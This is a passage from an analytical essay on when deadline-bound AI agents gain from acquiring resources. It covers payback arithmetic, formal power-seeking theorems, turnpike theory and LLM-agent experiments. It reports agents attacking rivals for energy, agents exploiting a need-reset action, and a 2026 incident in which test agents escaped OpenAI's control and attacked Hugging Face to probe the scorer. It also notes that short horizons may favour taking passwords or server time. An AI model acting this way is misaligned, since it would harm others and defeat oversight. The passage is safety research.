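The reserve formulas give the amount an agent needs, whereas Turner's argument is about how the agent chooses among options that are all good enough. The argument assumes that this choice depends only on utility, and not on effort, habit or caution. That assumption is false for an agent that collects one unit at a time and stops at 95%, and for one that prefers the least disruptive sufficient plan. Turner notes that imitating cautious behaviour can avoid the problem, because imitation favours some options regardless of their utility.

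He also distinguishes choosing outcomes at random from taking actions at random. In the game Pac-Man, a player who presses random buttons usually dies early, but a player who picks a random end state and competently steers towards it usually has to survive the first level to get there. A clumsy satisficer would rarely assemble a thousand units by accident. The argument is therefore a warning about capable agents whose designers have specified what counts as enough but not which of the sufficient plans to choose.

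### An upper limit on the stock

Designers can limit that choice by including a maximum in K. If the station must keep between 0 and 40 units, a stock of 41 is as much a failure as a stock of −1. With s = 1 and T = 100, a station that cannot control its noisy stock has a 91% chance of staying within both limits if it starts with 20 units, and an 85% chance if it starts with 25. With only the lower limit, starting with 25 units instead of 20 would raise the chance from 95% to 99%.

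Goals of this kind are called homeostatic, after the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. The online essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes them as a safer alternative to open-ended maximisation. Each of an agent's needs has a set point, and the agent's penalty grows with the square of the deviation from it in either direction. Once every need is close to its set point, further effort gains the agent almost nothing, so it can rest. Squaring also makes one large deviation worse than several small ones with the same total, so the agent has a reason to attend to whichever need is furthest off.

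The upper limit covers only the quantities that the designer names. A station with a 40-unit maximum in its tank could still fill a warehouse next door, save money for later purchases, or take control of the depot. All of these would keep the tank within its limit and might make it less likely to fall below zero. The essay concedes that instrumental goals such as accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks could remain unbounded, but argues that they would still be safer alongside homeostatic goals. It also argues that the agent should place less and less value on additional money or safety. It applies this even to safety checks, because an agent that had to be completely sure it was safe might use all the resources it could get on checking.

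Needs also recur, as hunger does after a meal. A homeostatic agent with no deadline may therefore consume an unlimited total over time, even though it never holds much at once. A deadline limits that total by limiting how long the agent draws on its surroundings. A maximum limits how much of the named stock it holds at any moment, but neither restricts what else it gathers.

### Foragers

Animals face a similar problem with body fat. A small bird in winter feeds by day and must store enough by dusk to last the night. The reserve it needs depends on how long and cold the night is and, if it is to survive the whole winter, on how often bad weather prevents feeding for a day or more.

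More fat protects a bird against starvation, but the added weight slows its escape from predators, and the extra hours of feeding expose it to attack. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston analysed this trade-off with the same kind of backward calculation that gives the stochastic viability kernel. At the best reserve, a little more fat would raise the risk of being killed by a predator as much as it lowered the risk of starving. Consistent with this, Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins reported in 1995 that great tits in an English wood were lighter when sparrowhawks were present.

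The time left also changes the value of fat. Another gram is of almost no use to a bird with ample reserves an hour before dawn, but early in a long night it may make the difference between surviving and starving. If food will be scarce for several days, fat will still be useful after the next morning, so a bird that planned only until dawn would store too little.

A deadline can also affect how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a bird needs 10 more units of food by dusk and can choose between two feeding sites that both yield 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 at the steady site and 6 at the variable one. If yields follow a bell curve, the bird has an 84% chance of getting enough at the steady site and a 63% chance at the variable one. If it needs 14 units, the variable site is better, with a 37% chance against 16%. Behavioural ecologists call such choices risk-sensitive foraging.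 An artificial agent that is about to fall short of its target at a deadline could have a similar reason to gamble, including with resources that belong to others.

### Experiments with bounded needs

The evidence so far on whether trained systems stop when they have enough comes from small simulations. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a homeostatic reward on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs that grew over time, and it earned a reward whenever it reduced them. The total reward for reducing needs in one attempt could not exceed the starting level of need, which Metoyer set at 0.75 points.

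Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. They learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. This failure did not maximise reward. In calculations made after the experiments, Metoyer found that solving the task could earn more than 0.75 on all 200 sampled layouts. The best plans he found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. In one setting, subtracting 0.1 points for each reset restored success in every run. Limiting what an agent can gain from excess therefore does not by itself determine what the agent will learn to do.

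*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on homeostatic tasks. In the simplest task, a body had a single need, whose level changed randomly by between −5 and +3 at each step. The model chose how much to eat from an unlimited supply and lost points if the level strayed more than 10 from its target. Each model played 10 trials of 100 steps and could see the full history of its actions and rewards. Both models mostly kept the level close to the target.

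When managing two independent needs, both models sometimes drove one far above its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its doses to 320 units or more at a time and finished 10,978 units above the target. In another, it managed both needs for about 40 steps before overfeeding one.

Every unit consumed earned a point, which gave some encouragement to eat, but this cannot explain the extreme cases. A level 10,978 above target loses almost 110,000 points per step, while a dose of 325 earns only 325. The supply was also unlimited, so the model had no reason to store up against a shortage. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to repeat recent actions and to default to maximising when uncertain. They report no overall failure rates, so the published examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Both models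 were small for their generation, and their prompts did not mention that the task would end after 100 steps.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding food gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompts described these rules and the available actions, including sharing energy with other agents and killing them to take theirs, but did not instruct the agents to survive.

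In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each could last about 20 steps by staying still, and an attack could only delay running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

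Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. The effect of that single sentence makes this doubtful, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the danger and the rules were the same in both versions. The models may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of survival story. The paper also does not give the number of trials, which appears to be small because every reported percentage is a multiple of one sixth, as it would be with six trials per condition.

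A second test gave the agents an explicit deadline of 20 steps to fetch a treasure to the north. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the route was safe, but in 33% of trials when the route crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. The prompt included a warning that an agent stepping into the zone would "die soon", so an agent might have turned back because it expected to die before reaching the treasure. The test does not distinguish this reason from a preference for staying alive.

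The simulation also showed one sign of satiation. In a world with two rich patches of food, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly settled down once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same conditions. The prompt didn't set a goal or specify how much energy was enough, so the difference must have come from the models.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave their agents an open-ended goal instead. Five small language models used energy for every word they generated and earned it by answering exam questions over 30 rounds. In the competitive version, each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy. Even so, when the researchers added a way to sabotage others that took little energy, the agents rarely used it. The contrast with the Sugarscape attacks suggests that an agent's treatment of its rivals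 depends heavily on the model and the setting, and cannot be inferred from whether its goal is bounded.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to survival with a known deadline. Its language-model agents die when their energy runs out or a fixed lifespan ends, and at each step they see how much energy and time they have left. In one logged encounter, two agents took energy from each other, and the second called it self-defence. The first then moved away to look for resources elsewhere. By the reserve formulas, stealing more energy would not help an agent survive if it had fifty units and three steps to live. Varying only the lifespan in such a world would test whether language models take the time left into account.

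## When acquiring resources pays off before the deadline

Without equipment that produces supplies, the station eventually runs out, and a larger reserve only delays the step at which this happens. Such equipment can keep the station going indefinitely, but the station has to spend supplies on it first and then wait for it to work. During that time the station holds less than if it had done nothing, so when the deadline is close, the equipment may not help in time or may even cause the station to run out.

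### A solar panel for the station

Suppose the station can build a solar panel for 6 units. The panel produces nothing for two steps and then yields 2 units per step, while the station keeps using 1 unit per step. We ignore storms for now.

A station that starts with x units and builds the panel at once has x − 6 left. It has x − 7 after one step and x − 8 after two, which is its lowest point. From the third step on, it gains two units and uses one, so its stock rises by one each step. A station that starts with at least 8 units can therefore build the panel and last forever. Waiting before building doesn't lower this requirement, because the stock falls by one for each step of delay.

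Sitting idle works when x is at least T. The finite-horizon viability kernel contains every stock from which either course of action works:

x ≥ min(T, 8).

With the panel, the requirement rises as the deadline increases to 8 steps, then stays the same for any longer deadline.

The table shows what the panel means for stations with different stocks and deadlines.

| Starting stock | Deadline 5 | Deadline 8 | Deadline 20 |
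|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Station fails either way | Station fails either way | Station fails either way |
| 5 to 7 | Panel ruled out | Station fails either way | Station fails either way |
| 8 to 19 | Panel permitted | Panel permitted | Panel necessary |
| 20 or more | Panel permitted | Panel permitted | Panel permitted |

For deadlines up to 8, the panel is never necessary, because any station that has enough units to acquire it can also last until the deadline without it. For longer deadlines, it is necessary exactly when the stock x is at least 8 and below the deadline T. For example, only a station with exactly 8 units needs the panel when the deadline is 9, but any station with 8 to 99 units needs it when the deadline is 100.

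A short deadline can also rule out building the panel. A station with 6 units and a deadline of 5 finishes with one unit to spare if it sits idle, but if it builds the panel, it breaks the limit one step later.

A station that needs the panel may not build it straight away. With 12 units and a deadline of 100, it can put off building for four steps, until its stock is down to 8. Someone who watched only those four steps could easily conclude that the station didn't need the panel.

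### Cost, delay and yield

The same reasoning works for other investments. Suppose the station uses w units per step, and installing the equipment uses c units. The equipment takes d steps to start and then yields y units per step. When it starts, the stock has fallen to x − c − wd. If y is at least w, the stock never falls below this level, so a station that hasn't run out by then never will. If y is less than w, the equipment only slows the decline, and the stock is lowest at the deadline.

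The payback time is d + c/y, which is 5 steps for the solar panel. By then the panel has yielded 6 units, and the station holds as much as it would have if it had not built it. A station that aims to finish with the largest possible stock should build whenever the deadline is more than 5 steps away and it can survive the low point. A station that only has to stay above zero has no reason to build unless the deadline is more than 8 steps away, because although the panel would put it ahead by step 6, it could last until step 8 without one.

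For a steady drain, the equipment can be necessary only if

T > d + c/min(y, w).

For the panel, the right-hand side is 2 + 6/1 = 8. A panel that yielded 200 units a step would replace the units used to build it almost as soon as it started, but the threshold would still be 8 because the station needs only one unit a step. A panel that yields half a unit a step has a threshold of 2 + 6/0.5 = 14. With a deadline of 20, it reduces the required starting stock from 20 to 17, but a station that relies on it alone will eventually run out.

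The threshold stays at 8 however productive the panel is, because the 6 units for the panel come out of the station's reserve. The station also needs 2 units to survive the two-step wait, and those 8 units would last it eight steps without the panel. If the station could borrow the 6 units and repay them after the deadline, it would need only 2 units of its own, and the panel could be necessary for any deadline longer than 2.

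Random shocks can also make the panel useful at shorter deadlines. Suppose the station has 12 units and a deadline of 10 steps, and random gains and losses with a standard deviation of one unit also affect its stock at each step. By the ruin formula, it has a 31% chance of running out if it does nothing and about a 1% chance if it builds the panel at once. The panel was only permitted when the drain was steady, but the shocks make it necessary if the designer requires a 95% chance of success.

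Even with shocks, building cannot help if the deadline comes within the payback time. As long as the panel doesn't affect the storms, a station that builds it never holds more through step 5 than it would have held without it. After step 5, the panel can help. If a storm at step 6 will destroy 10 units, a station that starts with 15 ends that step at −1 without the panel and at 1 with it.

A designer who wants to remove the agent's reason to acquire a resource should therefore compare the deadline with the payback time rather than with the later threshold of 8, which holds only when the drain is predictable. The comparison also depends on the task happening only once, because an agent that expects further tasks could make up what it spent on the resource over all of them.

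### A general model of acquisition

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove results about acquiring resources in a much broader setting. They wanted to test an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis that Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step the agent holds a set of resources, assigns some of them to regions, and takes one action in each region. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, return them, or produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter, or technologies that make new actions possible. The agent halts after a finite number of steps, then scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It always chooses a strategy with the highest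 possible total.

An action is null if it produces no new resources. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's state does not affect the agent's score. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources the agent assigned to it, and at least one action produces new resources. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no initial resources.

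Theorem 1 concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If some optimal strategy leaves unused the resources needed for a cheap lunch in this region, then at least one optimal strategy acquires resources there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by adding the cheap lunch to the original strategy. The total score stays the same because the addition uses nothing the strategy needs and changes only a region that doesn't affect the score.

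Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal strategy acquires resources from the region. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. The condition holds if a cheap lunch in this region would supply, in time, the resources for a strategy that scores more than u in the others. An agent that takes only null actions in this region can score at most u from the others, so its strategy isn't optimal when the condition holds.

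Applying this to a constraint requires a score that depends on the whole history, but the model scores only final states. One solution is to give the station's region a marker that flips permanently if any step passes without a unit of supply. The agent scores 1 if the marker has not flipped by the deadline, and 0 otherwise.

With 12 units and a deadline of 10, the station can already score 1, so u = 1 and no strategy can do better. Theorem 2 therefore does not apply, but Theorem 1 still does if, for example, a depot in another region holds supplies that the agent can collect without giving anything up. Some optimal strategies empty the depot and others leave it untouched, so acquisition is permitted. With 8 units and the same deadline, u = 0. The depot raises the attainable score to 1, so by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy draws on it, and acquisition is necessary.

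The two theorems therefore give very different results for an agent with a constraint and a sufficient reserve. An agent that maximises some quantity can nearly always do better with more resources, so it tends to meet the condition of Theorem 2. However, the model contains no chance events, and an agent that maximises its probability of success can usually raise that probability further.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's score by at most Δu, every optimal strategy still acquires resources there whenever those resources raise the score elsewhere by more than Δu. Meeting a constraint scored 0 or 1 can raise the score by at most 1, so an agent that also valued leaving the region untouched at more than 1 would always do better to leave it alone. If a goal's score has no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh any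 fixed value placed on the region.

All three theorems remain true if every strategy must have the same fixed number of steps, because the proofs combine plans that run side by side. But solar panels, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer as an example of a cheap lunch, don't meet their formal definition. The definition requires every action to preserve the resources assigned to it, and building a panel uses up 6 units immediately, even though the panel returns the energy later.

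The theorems as proved therefore cover acquisitions that return the units they use within a single step, such as picking up supplies left lying around. A deadline of ten steps gives the agent little reason to avoid those. To include the panel, the definition would have to allow a temporary loss and require that the agent not need the spent units before they come back. Whether an acquisition meets that requirement would depend on the number of units spent, the delay and the deadline.

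### The Bit Universe with a time limit

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell is a 0, a 1 or an X (spent). In each region at each step, the agent may burn one cell, permanently turning it into an X and gaining a unit of energy. It may also spend a unit of energy to flip one cell between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but is indifferent to one region, h.

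If the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy provably burns all the cells in h or all but one. The proof assumes that the agent starts without stored energy, since an agent with enough of it could flip every zero without burning any cells.

Part of the proof adds actions to the end of a strategy. If two cells in h are unburned and a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent can burn one of those cells and use the energy to turn the 0 into a 1. This raises its score, so the original strategy wasn't optimal. The step is valid because strategies can be any length, but an agent at its deadline cannot add more actions.

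If the agent has a fixed number of steps T, the result fails when T is small. The agent can burn at most T of the m cells in h, so if T is less than m − 1, at least two survive. In a universe with 100 cells per region and a deadline of 10 steps, at least 90 cells in h survive.

The result holds again when T is at least 2m. Because no region has more than m cells, the agent can do all its burning in the first m steps and all its flipping in the next m. It can therefore reach by the deadline any outcome it could reach with unlimited time, so the same outcomes are optimal. With 100 cells per region, the result fails for deadlines up to 98 and holds from 200 onwards.

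These thresholds come from the rule that the agent can burn only one cell per region per step. An agent that could burn 20 cells at a time would clear a region of 100 in five steps. The thresholds also depend on the goal. If the agent only needs at least five 1s by the deadline and there are three at the start, it has to burn just two cells, however much time it has.

### The turnpike

Long deadlines have a greater effect on agents that want to finish with as much as possible. Suppose a station can build any number of panels, including fractions of one, and wants the largest final stock. A new panel adds to that stock only if at least six steps remain, so the station should spend every spare unit on panels until fewer than six remain, then save. While it reinvests, its output eventually grows by about 22% a step, or a thousandfold about every 34 steps. Apart from the last few steps, the plan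 is the same whether the deadline is 50 steps away or 500.

Economists call this pattern the turnpike property, after the American word for a toll road. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the comparison in a 1958 book on economic planning, and *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes the passage. A driver going between two distant towns does best to take the turnpike, even if reaching and leaving it adds some distance. If the towns are close together and far from the road, "the best route may not touch the turnpike".

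The original theory used John von Neumann's model of an economy that produces goods from other goods. In this model, one mix of goods lets the whole economy grow at the fastest steady rate. Suppose a planner wants to finish with as much as possible of a different mix, such as one with far more steel. Over a long enough period, the planner should first move the economy towards the fastest-growing mix, let it grow, and convert it to the desired mix near the end. Planners who want quite different final mixes will therefore run their economies in much the same way for most of the time.

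*Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (McKenzie, 1963) proved that efficient plans converge to the fastest-growing mix in certain linear models of production. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) investigated how much of the theory still holds when the available production methods change over time. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) used the value loss method to derive turnpike theorems for a growth model that can change over time.

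In the basic model, this method compares the best plan with a simple one that goes straight to the fastest-growing mix, stays there, and converts at the end. Suppose the two changes of mix halve the simple plan's final output, and each period spent far from the fastest-growing mix loses at least 5% relative to a period spent on it. The best plan must do at least as well as the simple one, so it can spend no more than 13 periods far from that mix, because a fourteenth would bring its losses above half. This limit is the same whether the plan runs for 50 periods or 5,000.

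Trélat and Zuazua prove a more precise version for a class of control problems. The agent must take a system from a given starting state to a given final state, and it pays a penalty at each moment for its effort and for the system's distance from a target. If the plan is longer than some minimum length, the distance from the turnpike at time t is at most

C × D × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))),

where D measures how far the starting and final states are from the turnpike. The positive constants C and ν depend on the system and the penalties, but not on T or on either of those states. The first term shrinks as the agent leaves the start behind, and the second grows as the end approaches. If ν is 0.5 per step and the plan lasts 100 steps, the expression in brackets is about 1 at either end but only 0.007 ten steps in.

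This looks like a mathematical version of instrumental convergence, because agents with different end points follow nearly the same path in between. But the turnpike involves accumulation only if the goal rewards it. In the problems that Trélat and Zuazua treat in detail, the turnpike is a steady state that best balances effort against distance from the target. An agent that must hold a temperature near a set point, and is penalized for effort, would keep the temperature nearly constant and close to that point for most of a long plan.

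A constraint scored 0 or 1 does not necessarily produce a turnpike. All successful plans score the same, so a station with ample reserves has no reason to prefer the path of fastest growth. It would have a reason if the constraint also required a final stock far larger than the initial one.

How long a plan must be before it comes near the turnpike depends partly on the growth rate. In finance, turnpike theorems describe conditions under which investors with different attitudes to risk should hold similar portfolios if they invest for long enough. *Portfolio turnpikes* (1999) proves two such theorems but also objects that convergence often takes too long to matter. Growth of 2% a year would not triple an investment in 50 years. At 22% a step, the station's output would grow more than ten-thousandfold in 50 steps.

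### What shortens payback

Taking an existing resource is often quicker than building a new one. If the station could connect to a neighbour's working panel immediately for one unit, any station with at least one unit could last forever, and its threshold would fall from 8 steps to 1. Even if most stations had no need to build a panel under a ten-step deadline, they could still have a reason to take one.

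Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. A solar panel that captured a fifth of the sunlight would need about fifty days to collect the energy that burning the living matter would release almost at once.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue from their model that an agent will trade for resources only while trading brings in more than taking them would. They are replying to Mark Waser, who has argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so highly capable systems should tend to behave ethically. They think his view is reasonable for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

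A deadline can favour taking resources over building them. The consequences of theft often come later, through detection, retaliation or the loss of trading partners, and an agent that cares about nothing after Friday has no reason to avoid a penalty that arrives on Monday. A short horizon may therefore remove the reason to build and strengthen the reason to steal, at least for an agent with no other values against theft.

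The agent's speed also matters, because people usually set deadlines in hours or days, while the length of a step depends on the agent. If the station took one step a month, a one-week task would end long before any panel could make up for the resources used to add it. A software agent that acts once a second takes 604,800 steps in a week.

Faster action doesn't speed up the rest of the world, though. If a panel takes two months to arrive, a faster agent waits through more steps. Speed mainly helps an agent benefit sooner from things it can get through a computer network, such as information, passwords or time on other people's servers. The wait for these may be minutes or seconds, so a deadline too short for building a factory may still leave time to acquire them. Many agents working at once can shorten the wait further, because one can find a resource and share what it finds with the rest.

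In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on bounded tasks escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part and that the attack began within three days of their first contact with one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. If so, they were seeking access to information that could help them pass the tasks they already had.

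## What power-seeking theorems say about short horizons

If we know an agent's goal, we can work out whether more resources would help it before the deadline. We may not know the goals of future AI systems, so some researchers have asked what most possible goals would lead an agent to do in a given environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this kind. The paper proves that in certain environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, no matter how short-sighted the agent is. But its results about avoiding shutdown apply to agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future.

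### How POWER is calculated

POWER measures how well an agent starting in a given state would do, on average, if it had a random goal. For a state s and a discount factor g,

POWER(s, g) = (1 − g)/g × E[V*(s, g) − R(s)].

The reward function R gives each state a reward. V*(s, g) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s onwards under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. E averages over a range of reward functions that the researcher has to choose. A common choice gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

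The factor (1 − g)/g turns the total into a weighted average reward per step, because the weights on rewards after the start (g, g², g³ and so on) add up to g/(1 − g). The discount factor g determines how much of the weight goes to later steps. The next step has 90% of the weight when g = 0.1 and 1% when g = 0.99. The formula requires g to be strictly between 0 and 1, but Turner and colleagues extend it to 0 and 1 by taking limits.

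### Three states

In their main example, an agent can move left into one room, right into another, or into a dead end that represents shutdown. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of the two states or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them, and if it moves to the other, it must come straight back.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. In the right room, the agent can settle in the better of two states. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so each state has a POWER of 2/3.

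The state in the left room where the agent can stay has a restricted loop. At the first step, the agent takes the better of the two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. At the second step, it is in its starting state whatever it did before, and that reward averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats, so the POWER of this state is

(2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g).

| State | g near 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
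| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restricted loop | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Free choice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For a very short-sighted agent, the restricted loop is practically as good as the free choice. At g = 0.01, their POWER differs by less than 0.002, because the restriction matters only from the second step on, and that step has almost no weight. The dead end is clearly worse even at the shortest horizon, because it removes a choice the agent would have had immediately. A short horizon therefore makes differences in power negligible if they appear later, but not if they take effect at once.

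### Results that hold at every discount factor

POWER depends on the chosen range of reward functions. If only the dead end ever earned a reward, it would have the most POWER. To avoid relying on one choice, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, as in Turner's argument about satisficers. An option "tends" to be best if the number of shuffled versions that strictly favour it is at least as large as the number that strictly favour the alternative.

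The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right. The right room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left room, plus something extra, so swapping the rewards of matching states turns a preference for left into a preference for right. Reward functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. This holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1. For those strictly in between, Turner and colleagues also prove that reward functions favouring right can outnumber those favouring left.

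At g = 0, going left and going right can be equally likely to be optimal, because the agent compares only the rewards of the next states. Each direction leads to one next state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, either state is equally likely to have the higher reward. The right room gives the agent more freedom only after it has passed the entrance. With such rewards, all actions are equally likely to be optimal at g = 0 in any deterministic environment where each action leads to a different state.

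These results require the two options to match step for step, a condition that Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. In their example, the condition fails for shutdown because the dead end keeps the agent in one state from the first step, while an agent that goes right must first pass through an entrance where it can't stay. The right room therefore contains no exact copy of the dead end. Thorstad summarises the example as if the tendency to avoid shutdown held at every discount factor, but the theorem's conditions don't support that.

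### Results that need average reward

The theorems about shutdown use average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to g = 1. Anything that happens only finitely often has no effect on this average, so the entrance no longer matters. Only the agent's final pattern matters, meaning where it ends up and what it can keep doing there. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of final patterns contains a copy of another, the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one under most reward functions.

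For any given permanent state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually a single permanent state, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost ends the game in one fixed state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others available. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

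POWER changes continuously with g, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at g = 1 also does so for any g close enough to 1. How close g must be depends on the environment. For example, a horizon of a thousand steps may be too short if the extra options are ten thousand steps away. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with g close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they make no such conjecture about short-sighted agents.

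Even far-sighted agents may pass up a state with more POWER if reaching it requires a detour. In an example from *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which offers a third career and still allows college later. Trade school therefore gives access to all three careers. With uniform rewards for the careers and no discounting, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is the better choice two times out of three.

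In the discussion of that essay, Turner agrees that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can only plan a few steps ahead. Power prepares the agent for situations it can't yet foresee, so a short lookahead can make an agent more inclined to gather it.

### POWER with a deadline

A discount factor never cuts off the future, so to model a deadline we can count rewards over exactly T steps instead. One version uses the average reward over those steps. Starting from the restricted loop, this version gives 2/3 for T = 1, 7/12 for T = 2, 11/18 for T = 3, and 7/12 for T = 4.

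Another version scores only the state the agent is in at step T. If transitions are deterministic and the agent can be in any of N states at that step, the best of N uniform rewards averages N/(N + 1). The restricted loop then has the same POWER as the free choice for every T, because the agent can wait in the state where it can stay and switch at the last step if the other state is better. The restriction reduces power only over goals that depend on what happens before step T.

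The average-reward theorem applies to this second version if the model is changed slightly, so that the state includes a clock and whatever state the agent reaches at step T becomes permanent. The average reward over an endless future is then the reward for that final state. The theorem therefore implies that, for most goals, the action from which the agent can reach more final states by the deadline is at least as good as the other, even if the task lasts only ten steps.

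The deadline determines which final states an agent can reach. Suppose going left takes the agent to a hall in one step and then, in a second step, to any of three rooms, where it stays. Going right takes it down a corridor for four steps and then, in a fifth, into any of 100 rooms. With a deadline of three steps, going left can end in three states, while going right can end in only one, partway down the corridor. If the rewards for final states are independent and uniform, going left is best with probability 3/4. With a deadline of ten steps, going right can end in 100 states and is best with probability 97%.

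### Experiments in mazes

Harris, with help from Simon Suo, calculated POWER in small simulated mazes. At each step the agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was. The researchers drew random rewards for the cells, computed the best policy for each draw, and averaged the results. They repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

At g = 0.01, a cell's POWER depended almost entirely on its number of neighbouring cells. Junctions had the most POWER, corridors had less, and dead ends had the least, wherever they were in the maze. This follows from the definition, because as g approaches 0, a cell's POWER approaches 2/3 if the agent can stay or move to one neighbour, 3/4 with two neighbours, and 4/5 with three.

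At longer horizons, position in the whole maze mattered more. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of neighbours. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner, while from the other, more central junction it can reach every cell within 7. The two junctions had nearly equal POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the central one had more for the far-sighted agent. As the horizon lengthened, POWER gradually became concentrated in a few central cells. The same happened on a larger, irregular map with 220 cells.

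POWER rises with the horizon when the agent can stay in any cell, because a more patient agent can copy a less patient one and then stop in the right place. Harris's claim that it always rises is false, since the POWER of the restricted loop falls as g increases.

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) reports follow-up experiments that placed two agents with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells. One agent represented a human, and the other a more capable AI that adapted to the human's fixed behaviour. States that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. When the agents could pass through each other, the correlation was −0.54 at the shorter horizon (g = 0.1) and −0.32 at the longer one (g = 0.99), so shortening the horizon didn't reduce the conflict, at least by this measure.

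When a rule barred the agents from sharing a cell, the correlation weakened to −0.45 at g = 0.1, because both agents lost options when they were next to each other. At g = 0.99 it strengthened, also to −0.45, and the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above g = 0.9, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 10 steps. They call this observation anecdotal and did not publish the data.

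These are toy environments with random rewards and perfectly optimised policies. Their agents cannot build, store or trade anything, and the only resource is a good position. The experiments show how the definition behaves as the horizon changes, but not how long a horizon a real system would need before control over people became useful to it.

### Empowerment

An older measure of an agent's influence, empowerment, has an explicit horizon. The n-step empowerment of a state is the most information, in bits, that the agent's next n actions can transmit to the state at step n. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses the simplest form, in which the agent picks all n actions in advance. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that in a deterministic world, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. A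 dead end has 0 bits, and a state from which the agent can reach exactly two states has 1 bit.

Researchers often choose n for practical reasons. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used five steps, which let a simulated agent take other rooms into account and kept the calculation manageable. With up to nine actions per step, five steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. *Empowerment* (2013) describes problems with both very short and very long horizons. A short horizon misses anything just beyond it, even something that would completely change the agent's prospects. If the horizon is so long that the agent can produce every possible sensor reading from anywhere, all states have the same empowerment.

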